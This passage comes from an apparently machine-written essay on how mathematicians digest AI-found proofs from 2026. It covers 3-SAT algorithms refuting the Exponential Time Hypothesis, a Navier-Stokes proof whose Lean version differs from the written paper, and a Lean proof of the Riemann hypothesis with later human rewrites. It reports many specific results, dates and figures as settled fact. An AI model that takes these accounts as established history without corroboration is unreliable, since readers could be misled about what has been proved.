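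| Rule | Effect of adding the explanation | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | No clear difference | The rule saves no work |
| Win in two moves | Better scores (p = 0.028) | The rule is short, and counting pairs replaces a search through replies |
| Win in three moves | Worse scores (p = 0.005) | The rule is too long to learn in full |

(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the explanation had no effect.)

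The researchers also asked some participants to describe their strategies in writing, and nobody gave a good description of how to win in three moves. The full rule has seven parts. The online participants rarely described more than two of them, and a small group of university students rarely more than four. The researchers suggest that the explanation did harm because people learned only part of the rule. Learning part of a rule can leave someone worse off than learning none of it if they stop looking at the board and apply a condition they have misunderstood.

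The rule that helped was therefore short enough to learn and saved more work than it took to apply, as Michie's human window requires. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only three rules, and the longest was also paired with the hardest positions. The researchers also based their estimate of how much people could learn partly on what the same participants wrote. The separate student sample was too small to confirm either the benefit or the harm.

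The harmful rule may also just need a better explanation. Noughts and crosses players often call a move that creates two pairs a fork. Someone who already knows what a fork is could learn the rule for winning in three moves as "make a threat that your opponent has to block, then play a fork". Suppose X has the top-left corner and O has the square next to it in the top row. X takes the bottom-left corner, and O has to block on the left side. X then takes the centre, which gives X a pair on each diagonal.

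That version omits one condition, that the fork must leave your opponent with no pairs, but a learner could add it later. The participants had to take in the whole rule at once, in one short session. The researchers suggest teaching short, easy steps before harder ones.

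## Which proofs found by AI have people been able to follow?

A mathematical proof gives a reason for every step, so it is more useful to someone trying to learn a superhuman idea than a chess endgame table, which contains perfect moves but no reasons for them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous results faster than mathematicians could digest them, which means turning correct but obscure proofs into ones that people can read, teach and build on. Digesting the proof of one of the most surprising results took days, but experts had learned very little from another after two weeks.

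### What the new 3-SAT algorithm does

Imagine a panel of switches and a set of rules. Each rule lists up to three conditions, such as "switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on", and is satisfied if at least one of them is true. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting of 100 switches would mean checking about 10³⁰ of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of switches and c is a fixed number above zero. Roughly, adding a certain number of switches would always double the work, however clever the method.

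OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis (ETH). In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of the method using only school-level polynomials.

The algorithm counts the settings that satisfy every rule. A setting scores 1 for each rule it satisfies and 0 for each rule it breaks. Multiplying a setting's scores gives 1 if it satisfies every rule and 0 otherwise, so adding these products over all settings gives the count. If the 100 switches could be split into two groups of 50, and no rule involved switches from both groups, you could count the valid settings of each group separately and multiply the two counts. That would mean trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰, over 500 trillion times fewer. But in a hard puzzle the rules connect all the switches, so they can't be split this way.

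The algorithm gets around this by using a number T to change the rules gradually. At T = 0 the puzzle is the original one, and at certain other values of T it splits into teams. As T changes, the total follows a polynomial curve, so a few totals from values where the puzzle splits are enough to reconstruct the curve and work out the total at T = 0.

Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The puzzle doesn't split, because both rules mention switch 2. Now count "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and in the second rule only, replace switch 2 with a blend:

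(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

At T = 1 the second rule is "switch 3 or switch 3 is on", which no longer involves switch 2. Three settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule and one setting of switch 3 obeys the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. As the dial turned, the value of two of the original five good settings, those with switch 2 on and switch 3 off, fell steadily from 1 to 0. The total is therefore 5 − 2T, a straight line with slope −2. Someone who knew only the slope and the total at T = 1 could work back along the line from 3 to 5, the right count.

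In a large puzzle, finding the slope takes a lot of computation because it depends on both teams at once. A hard puzzle also has too many links between teams to cut them all at one dial position. The algorithm therefore lets some rules use a summary of another team, such as how many of its switches are on, and tries every combination of summary values. Three summaries that each run from 0 to 10 give 1,331 combinations. The difficult part of OpenAI's proof is keeping the computation low for counting within teams, going through the summaries, and finding the slopes, all at the same time.

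The running time is 2 to the power n/f(n), where f(n) keeps growing as n does. Doubling the work takes about f(n) extra switches, so no fixed number is always enough, and the hypothesis is false. But f(n) grows extremely slowly, at best like the square root of the logarithm of n. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, so nobody will ever solve a real puzzle faster with it.

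A reader who has followed this can apply it to another problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The best known method takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps for 50 cities. You could turn the problem into switches by using one for each city in each place on the route, which makes 2,500. The new algorithm would be competitive only if f(2,500) were about 50, but the square root of the logarithm of 2,500 is less than 3. So a much better algorithm for 3-SAT does not give a better one for planning routes.

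### Simpler proofs within two days

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (28 October 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. They could aim for simplicity instead of the best running time because any f(n) that grows without limit refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's paper to anyone who wanted to understand the proof.

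A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. In a statement that Cook (2026) quotes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they say they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own. By then the idea had also spread outside the field. In *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Siggy (2026), who has a doctorate in physics, roughly outlined the argument for a general blog.

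Anthropic had found a different algorithm, described in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026). According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, but the paper's web page is still labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

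Anthropic's algorithm turns the puzzle into a set of tables. Every two tables share a string of bits, each table keeps its own copy, and the sum counts only the cases where the copies agree. The algorithm rewrites these tests of agreement as sums of simpler terms, some with minus signs. A small example shows why this could help. If a and b are two bits, the formula

½ × (1 + (−1)ᵃ(−1)ᵇ)

equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. Each of its two terms is a product of a part for a and a part for b, so the tables holding a and b can be handled separately. Rewriting the tests one at a time would save nothing, because every test would double the number of terms. As Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains, the algorithm instead rewrites whole groups of tests together, so that each term is cheap to add up in its own order. It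 then merges groups of tables and repeats the process.

People have also found limits to what these methods can do, much as Murty did for Euclid's proof. In the example with three switches, the weight of switch 2 in the second rule is 1 − T, which is 1 at the start and 0 where the link is cut. In general, such a weight is a polynomial that starts at 1, so it can be 0 at only a few dial positions. Dias and Lima prove that there must be a position where the method cuts only a few links, and a tangled puzzle takes a long time to solve there. This version of the method therefore needs time of at least 2^(c√n) on random puzzles, where c is a constant. They point out that their argument does not apply to OpenAI's two sharper versions, which also suggests that they understand why the method works.

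Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm within days. For puzzles with as many rules as switches, the original beats the best earlier methods only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules. He lowered that threshold to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also proved that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's could help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

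Majdoddin's paper looks like the fourth grade of grasp, since it extends the idea and explains its limits. But Claude models developed the proofs and drafted the text, while he chose the questions and decided on every statement, so it is weaker evidence of one person's understanding than Murty's theorem was. O'Donnell's and Kintali's expositions and Mazor and Pass's new proof are better evidence that specialists had grasped the idea, though nobody tested these specialists without their computers.

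### More results than anyone could read

On 6 October, three weeks before the 3-SAT result, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that it said solved 372 open problems. They included a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers and a proof of the unique games conjecture, an influential claim about how hard it is to find approximate answers to certain puzzles. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and that the results would take a while to process.

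An expert who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all. The manuscripts cover many fields, so experts could divide the reading, but each field has a limited number of people who can read its hardest papers. When the 3-SAT result arrived, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he and others were still struggling to digest earlier results as new ones kept coming.

People choose which results to work through first. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a 30 October post about a talk by his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, on the proof of the unique games conjecture. The post appeared less than four weeks after the release. A result that nobody needs could wait much longer, even if its proof is easier.

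An internal Claude model produced another proof, which settled one of Aaronson's own conjectures. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson says that he has not yet understood the proof but hopes to. He believes it because a computer has checked a version in Lean and because human experts have gone over it and understood it. Some of them have already written an exposition. He adds that he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture, so even the person who posed a question may need someone else to explain the answer.

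The shortest of the famous AI proofs is a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic posted on 2 December 2026. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, acting on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. The paper constructs a transformation that doesn't. According to the December 2026 account in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer checks. It is too early to judge how easily people outside the company will follow the proof. Five pages are quick to read, but people can sometimes confirm a short counterexample without learning how to find another, just as they can check the multiplication of 59 by 509.

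### The proof that was not written for humans

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. The problem carried a million-dollar prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

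The paper is 166 pages long, and an AI drafted it. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult "to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans".

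OpenAI also published a version in Lean, in which a computer checked every step. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the steps the computer checked are not always the steps in the paper, so a reader stuck on a step that looks wrong can't assume from the Lean version that it is right.

They begin with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT a false proof of it, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factoring is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT wrote a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted this proof, but anyone who took that as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

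In the Navier-Stokes proof they describe two mismatches in detail. One concerns derivatives, which measure how fast a quantity changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. At one point the paper bounds m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it was built from. The closest Lean theorems need m + 5, so the computer has confirmed only a weaker statement than the paper's.

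The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions are the same. The Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument, using an easier fact and an extra derivative instead of a theorem that the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that a written proof that differs from the checked one needs the same scrutiny from human readers as any other proof. They do not claim that this written proof is wrong. The Lean proof still establishes that the equations can blow up, and needing an extra derivative does no harm if the rest of the argument works with it, as it does in Lean. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That theorem covers all possible texts, so a patient person can still compare two particular passages, as they did.

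Because of the mismatch, readers have two proofs to learn from, and the one in ordinary language is less certain to be correct. Someone who can't see why m + 4 derivatives are enough might be missing something, or might have found a mistake. The Lean proof can't settle which, because nobody has checked that step in Lean. The reader could learn the argument with m + 5, or ask for a Lean proof of the exact line in doubt. Comparing the texts may also be getting easier. Bastounis and colleagues report that ChatGPT took about three minutes to describe each mismatch, although they had told it where to look.

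The 3-SAT result has a milder version of the same problem. Fortnow and Szeider both note that the running-time bound OpenAI proved in Lean is slightly weaker than the one claimed in its paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, and people can check the main idea themselves.

### What a checked proof leaves out

Mathematicians agree that they want more than a list of true statements, but they disagree about what to call the rest and how to reward it. In a 2026 lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao asked for more credit for digestion, the work of understanding a proof. Mathematicians traditionally give most of the credit to the first person to prove a result, which makes little sense if an AI proves it overnight and people then spend a year learning to understand it.

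Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, offers a more specific proposal in *If math is more than proof* (2026), published on Tao's blog. He wants universities to reward what he calls motivated explanations, which answer the question "how would you think of that?" Unlike popularisation, they can be as technical as the subject requires. A proof usually begins with definitions, but a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It can also begin with an idea that is slightly wrong, show where it fails, and repair it.

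Dias and Lima's account of the 3-SAT algorithm comes close to this. They start by splitting the switches into teams, which fails because some rules involve switches from different teams. Changing the rules lets the puzzle split, but the new puzzle has a different count. The dial solves this by connecting the two puzzles. A reader who met the dial as a definition on the first page could check every step and still wonder where the dial came from.

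Sanderson admits that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations", meaning that nobody can verify them as strictly as proofs. He thinks it is enough in practice to ask whether it is clear where each new idea comes from. But readers are poor judges of their own understanding, as the Harvard students were when they felt they had learned more from a polished lecture. Readers might feel they could have found an idea themselves and still be unable to use it. AI systems can write explanations too, so credit for explanations could run into the same trouble as credit for proofs. A committee could reduce both difficulties by checking whether readers can use an explanation to solve new problems.

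He also gives an example of how little credit this work has received. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of experts' introductions to the subject. Gowers has said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job if he hadn't already won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that an argument must be shareable and intelligible to count as a proof. If they are right, a Lean file that nobody can follow isn't a proof, even if it convinces everyone that the theorem is true.

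One reply is that a checked result is knowledge whether or not anyone has understood it. Mathematicians already act as if this were true. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof, but that it was now safe to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. People can also build on a result without knowing why it holds. Hundreds of published results, perhaps thousands, assumed the hypothesis, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to base similar results on a weaker assumption. That assumption rules out, for example, running times of 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹, and the new algorithms are not close to being that fast. Researchers can tell that the assumption survives from the speed of the algorithms, without knowing how they work.

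The reply is right that knowledge can pass from one person to another by testimony, but it doesn't show that understanding is optional. Someone who knows only that the hypothesis is false can't tell whether a similar algorithm might one day be fast enough to use. Dias and Lima and Majdoddin could address that question because they had studied the method. The dispute over the word "proof" matters less than whether mathematicians treat a question as finished once a computer has checked the answer.

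### Why people followed some proofs faster

The three proofs with known lengths differ in other ways too.

| Result | Length | Methods | Central idea | What readers had achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | About 60 pages | Polynomials, networks, error-correcting codes | A dial that splits the puzzle | Simpler proofs in 2 days and an 18-page proof in a month |
| Navier-Stokes | 166 pages | Estimates for fluid equations, Fourier analysis | Hard for readers to extract | Little understanding after 2 weeks |
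| Invariant subspace | 5 pages | Operators on infinite-dimensional spaces | Not yet clear | Anthropic's researchers had confirmed it |

The number of fields a proof draws on seems to predict little about whether people can follow it. The 3-SAT proof combines tools from several areas, while the disputed passages of the Navier-Stokes proof use methods that specialists in fluid equations know well. An unfamiliar tool isn't much of an obstacle if readers can see what it is for and look it up.

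Length fits the order better, but it can't be the whole explanation. At an hour a page, 60 pages would take 60 hours, but the first simpler proofs appeared within two days. So O'Donnell and Kintali probably did not study every line at that pace before writing their own versions. A reader who finds the main idea can rebuild much of the argument and skip whatever only improves the running time.

The best predictor of whether people can follow a proof therefore seems to be a central idea that they can state briefly. Once readers know that idea, they can see which details matter and leave out the rest or replace it with something easier. The Navier-Stokes proof also leaves some room to simplify, since the Lean version works with an extra derivative, but readers can't tell which estimates they can safely loosen until they understand how the whole argument fits together.

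With so few cases, other explanations are possible. Computer scientists had a strong reason to study the 3-SAT algorithm, because so much of their work depended on the hypothesis. They also had a second proof from Anthropic to compare it with. The Navier-Stokes proof may contain an equally simple idea that is hard to find in the AI's writing. If so, its readers have the same trouble, on a much larger scale, as the people who had to work out that p1 meant "parent", and a better explanation could help them quickly.

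## How much of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis do people understand?

The Riemann hypothesis describes how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that it was very probably true, and it became perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Computers confirmed it within a day, but Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

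### What the hypothesis says

Of the first million whole numbers, 78,498 are prime. A standard formula, which assumes that primes thin out smoothly, predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before, but Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that, according to the hypothesis, the primes never stray too far from the expected pattern. Roughly, the error grows no faster than the square root of the number you count up to, and the square root of one million is 1,000.

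Riemann studied the primes through the zeta function, which doesn't appear to involve them:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯

When s is 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) shows how Leonhard Euler got the same number from the primes alone, by multiplying one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. The factors for 2, 3 and 5 are 4/3, 9/8 and 25/24, which already multiply to 1.5625. The full product equals the total because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

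The input s can also be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a map. For some inputs the sum has no total, but there is only one smooth way to extend the function to them. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part 1/2, and so lie on a vertical line called the critical line. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these zeros, all on the line.

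A generalized version makes the same claim about related functions, which weight the term for each whole number according to its remainder after division by a fixed number. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the example of division by 4, where numbers of the form 4k+1 get a plus sign, those of the form 4k+3 get a minus sign, and even numbers drop out. If the generalized hypothesis is true, primes are spread very evenly among the possible remainders.

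### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge proved both versions and released a four-page note and a Lean archive of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that he thought it inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read. At ten seconds a line, reading the archive would take 24 working years. The claim itself fits in two of the files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* explains that one file states the theorems and the other proves them by citing results from the remaining 175,185.

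Some reports gave the proof a different length. *Riemann und die Maschine* (Aigner 2026) put it at about 250,000 pages. The number comes from a joking aside by Alpöge, who said he had amused himself by producing a written version that long. He said its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. A text that spells out points like that can be almost any length, so its page count doesn't show how long the argument is.

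Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the archive on the day of its release and reported that every file compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the work with his own scripts and reported that an independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the proof uses (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof of the original hypothesis.

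Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. They ask whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The proof passed checks on all four, so the theorem is true, but none of the questions is about why it is true.

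On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, other readers had found problems in it using AI models.

Alpöge had also worked on two other results announced that day, both about fluids with no outside force acting on them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the three by how well people had digested them. The result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first because it had a human-readable proof. The Navier-Stokes result came second because its general strategy was clear but it still needed a properly written proof. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected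 people to need some time to digest it, but thought having a human author to ask would help. All three proofs relied heavily on AI, so using AI doesn't by itself determine how readable a proof is.

### The first two weeks of rewriting

*Bernhard Riemann* (2026) quotes a 1991 interview in which the French mathematician André Weil said that in his youth he had hoped to prove the hypothesis, and that later he had still hoped to read and understand a proof. After 20 November, number theorists began trying to write a proof that a person could read.

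Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the next day and a 265-page version the day after. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes and their powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

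Meanwhile, volunteers tidied the Lean archive. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) lists a proposal of 22 November to eliminate 101,512 files, about two thirds of those then in the shared copy. The proposal would remove 28,169 "thin wrappers", files that do little besides pass on another file's result. It would also merge files, which doesn't shorten the argument.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a complete rewrite of the proof in Lean. Its compact edition is about 150 times shorter than the original, and someone reading a line every ten seconds could finish it in eight weeks. Rubinstein puts that edition at about 76,000 lines and another, intended to be readable, at about 300,000.

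By the end of the month Baiying Liu had posted a written proof of the generalized hypothesis, about 700 pages long. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. Liu used AI for drafting, reasoning and checking, and thanks a reader for finding an error. The Lean checks don't cover this text, so it needs the same scrutiny as Masullo's.

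Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, lectured on the proof on 1 December. Hundreds of mathematicians attended, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day Olga Holtz posted a short derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which builds on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. Holtz states that she does not derive one arithmetic bound.

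| Date in 2026 | Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | 17,374,215 lines | Nothing |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| 25 November | Sernau's compact edition, in Lean | 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code | Nothing |
| End of November | Liu's written proof | About 700 pages | Nothing, if it is correct |
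| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | Short | The arithmetic bound |

The Lean proof got shorter as people removed repetition, while the written versions mostly got longer as they proved more. Holtz's version is short because it stops before the hardest part.

### What a zero off the line would do

The argument has two halves. One shows that a certain sum over primes can't get too large, and the other shows that a zero off the critical line would make it too large. The half about zeros is much easier to follow.

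Take every power of a prime up to some number y, counting the primes themselves. For y = 10 these are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. For each such n, multiply the natural logarithm of its prime by y/n − 1, then add up the results. For y = 10 the total is 9.11. A smooth formula gives nearly the same answer:

y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π

Here γ is about 0.577, and for y = 10 the formula gives 9.09. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) plots the gap between the sum and the formula for y up to ten million. If the hypothesis is true, the gap is never more than about 0.046 × √y. At y = ten million, the sum is about 145 million and that limit is about 146.

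Each zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4 and so on, adds a wave to the gap, and the zero's real part determines how fast that wave grows. A zero on the critical line adds a wave that grows like √y, while a zero with real part 0.6 would add one that grows like y⁰·⁶. Suppose we know that the gap never rises above y⁰·⁵⁵ for large y. The faster wave would eventually exceed that bound, though perhaps only when y is very large. If the zero had imaginary part 14, the combined wave from it and its mirror image at −14 would have a height of about y⁰·⁶/98, which overtakes y⁰·⁵⁵ only when y reaches about 10⁴⁰, far too large for anyone to rule out such a zero just by adding up primes.

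Other waves might still cancel the fast one whenever it was about to break through the ceiling, but an argument by the German mathematician Edmund Landau rules this out. Subtracting the gap from the ceiling gives a quantity that is never negative for large y. We divide it by yˢ⁺¹ and add up the results for all y (strictly, we take an integral). Each term is like one of Feynman's arrows. If s is an ordinary number, the arrows all point the same way. If s is a complex number with the same real part, each arrow keeps its length but turns in a new direction. Arrows that point in different directions can't reach further than the same arrows laid in a straight line, so wherever the complex total grows without limit, the ordinary total must too.

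A zero with real part 0.6 would make the complex total grow without limit as s approached the zero from the right. The ordinary total would then have to do the same as s approached 0.6. But it doesn't, because the zeta function has no zeros on the real line between 0 and 1, so the zero can't exist. The same reasoning works for any real part above 1/2, given a low enough ceiling. It also rules out zeros to the left of the critical line, because they would have mirror images to the right.

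The newer versions count only some of the primes. If you allow numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, then 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), but 7 still doesn't factor. Number theorists call primes like 7 inert, and in this system they are the primes of the form 4k + 3. Liu and Holtz replace i with the square root of −d, for a suitable prime d, and count only the primes that are inert in that system.

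Leaving out the other primes brings in the zeros of a second function, which depends on d. If the second function had the same stray zero, the two waves would cancel. Holtz uses an established tool, the quadratic large sieve, to find a d for which they don't cancel. She also shows that the ceiling only needs to hold on average at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on.

### Where the ceiling comes from

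The other half of the proof provides the ceiling by bounding one quantity from above and below. A small version of the argument works on squared paper. If two arrows run in different directions from one grid point to two others, the area of the parallelogram they span is at most the product of their lengths. This area is also a whole number of grid squares, so it is at least 1.

Now suppose that both coordinates of one arrow are multiples of 7. If you shrink that arrow by a factor of 7, it still ends on a grid point, so the area is still at least 1. The lengths of the original arrows must therefore multiply to at least 7. The more often primes divide the coordinates, the longer the arrows have to be. So if the arrows are short, primes can't divide the coordinates very often.

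In the proof, the arrows lie in a space with a huge number of dimensions, and a determinant measures the volume they span. The arrows come from theta functions, which are sums such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + ⋯ whose exponents are squares. High derivatives of these functions, suitably scaled, are divisible by surprisingly high powers of the inert primes. In a simple case, an inert prime p divides the a-th derivative roughly a/p + a/p³ + a/p⁵ + ⋯ times, which is about 101 times for p = 3 and a = 270. Each factor of p contributes log p to the logarithm of the volume, so p contributes about a × (log p)/p in total. The sum over primes also contains (log p)/p, which connects the two halves of the proof.

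To get a low enough ceiling, Alpöge borrowed an idea from a related problem. Weil had proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary approach. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times over at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

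Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain serves as one more repetition of the zero. Claude astonished Alpöge by suggesting that, for primes up to x, the chain should have about √x lifts.

Liu's version shows what the chain achieves. With two small corrections left out, it bounds the logarithm of the volume, averaged over the arrows, as follows:

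A − 3L ≤ average ≤ A − mR + L

A is a large main term, m is the number of lifts, and L is an allowance for errors. R measures how far the contribution of the primes exceeds what is expected. The main terms cancel, leaving mR ≤ 4L, so R is at most 4L/m. For example, if L were 5 and m were 1,000, R would be at most 0.02. After scaling, the errors grow no faster than a tiny power of x, so dividing by about √x gives almost exactly the upper bound the hypothesis requires. The inequality also allows R to be very negative, but this doesn't matter because Landau's argument requires only an upper bound.

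By this point, a reader knows why a longer chain helps, but not why the two bounds hold. Liu spends about 600 pages proving the bounds, then only seven on the half about zeros. The proof of the lower bound is the longest part, at 229 pages. It uses Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of solutions to equations, and Selmer groups, which number theorists use to measure obstacles to solving those equations.

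### What people can follow, use and rebuild

People understand the half about zeros well. Holtz reached the fourth grade of grasp by rebuilding it in a different form and finding that it needs less than the original did. A separate computer check verified this half with the ceiling as an explicit assumption, which confirms where the two halves join. Anyone willing to take the ceiling on trust can follow the rest with standard tools.

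The overall plan for the other half is also clear enough to use. On 29 November Axiom and Liu independently extended the method to larger number systems, such as numbers of the form a + b√2. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) relies on a formula from the literature for the size of the main term. Liu reached much the same result in a different way. Extending a proof to new cases in nine days usually means someone understands it well. But Axiom builds AI mathematicians and Liu worked with AI too, so we can't tell how much of that understanding is human.

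Nearly everyone relies on the machine for the two bounds themselves. Rubinstein's guide takes them from the Lean code or leaves them as hypotheses, and Holtz's derivation does not reach them. Liu's text gives specialists every step to read, but writing out the steps with AI's help does not show an ability to reconstruct them without it. Even Alpöge, who chose the analogy with Stepanov and guided the search, says he has little mastery of the kind of functions the chain uses. He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

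### Twelve fields of mathematics

Few people can follow the bounds partly because they draw on so many specialties. Zador compared the breadth of five Lean proofs. Two were found with AI, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. People found the other three, including Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigned each Lean file to a field.

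The Riemann proof was the broadest on both of his measures. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 equally used fields, and in 29% of the cases where one step used another, the two steps came from different fields. Someone who knows only one field would repeatedly reach steps that depend on another specialist's work.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that he generated the map automatically. He sorted files by their names and the names of the results inside them, and used a rougher method for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier-Stokes. The treemap project also predicted the field of each file in the Riemann archive, but its predictions matched the field a language model assigned from reading the file only about half the time. The count may also depend on what Mathlib already contains, because a proof has to supply whatever background the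 library lacks.

Zador also reports that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. If so, no part of it requires a concept that people can't form. Human specialists developed the ideas it combines, so the difficulty lies in how many there are and how they fit together.

### Will it shrink to fit one person?

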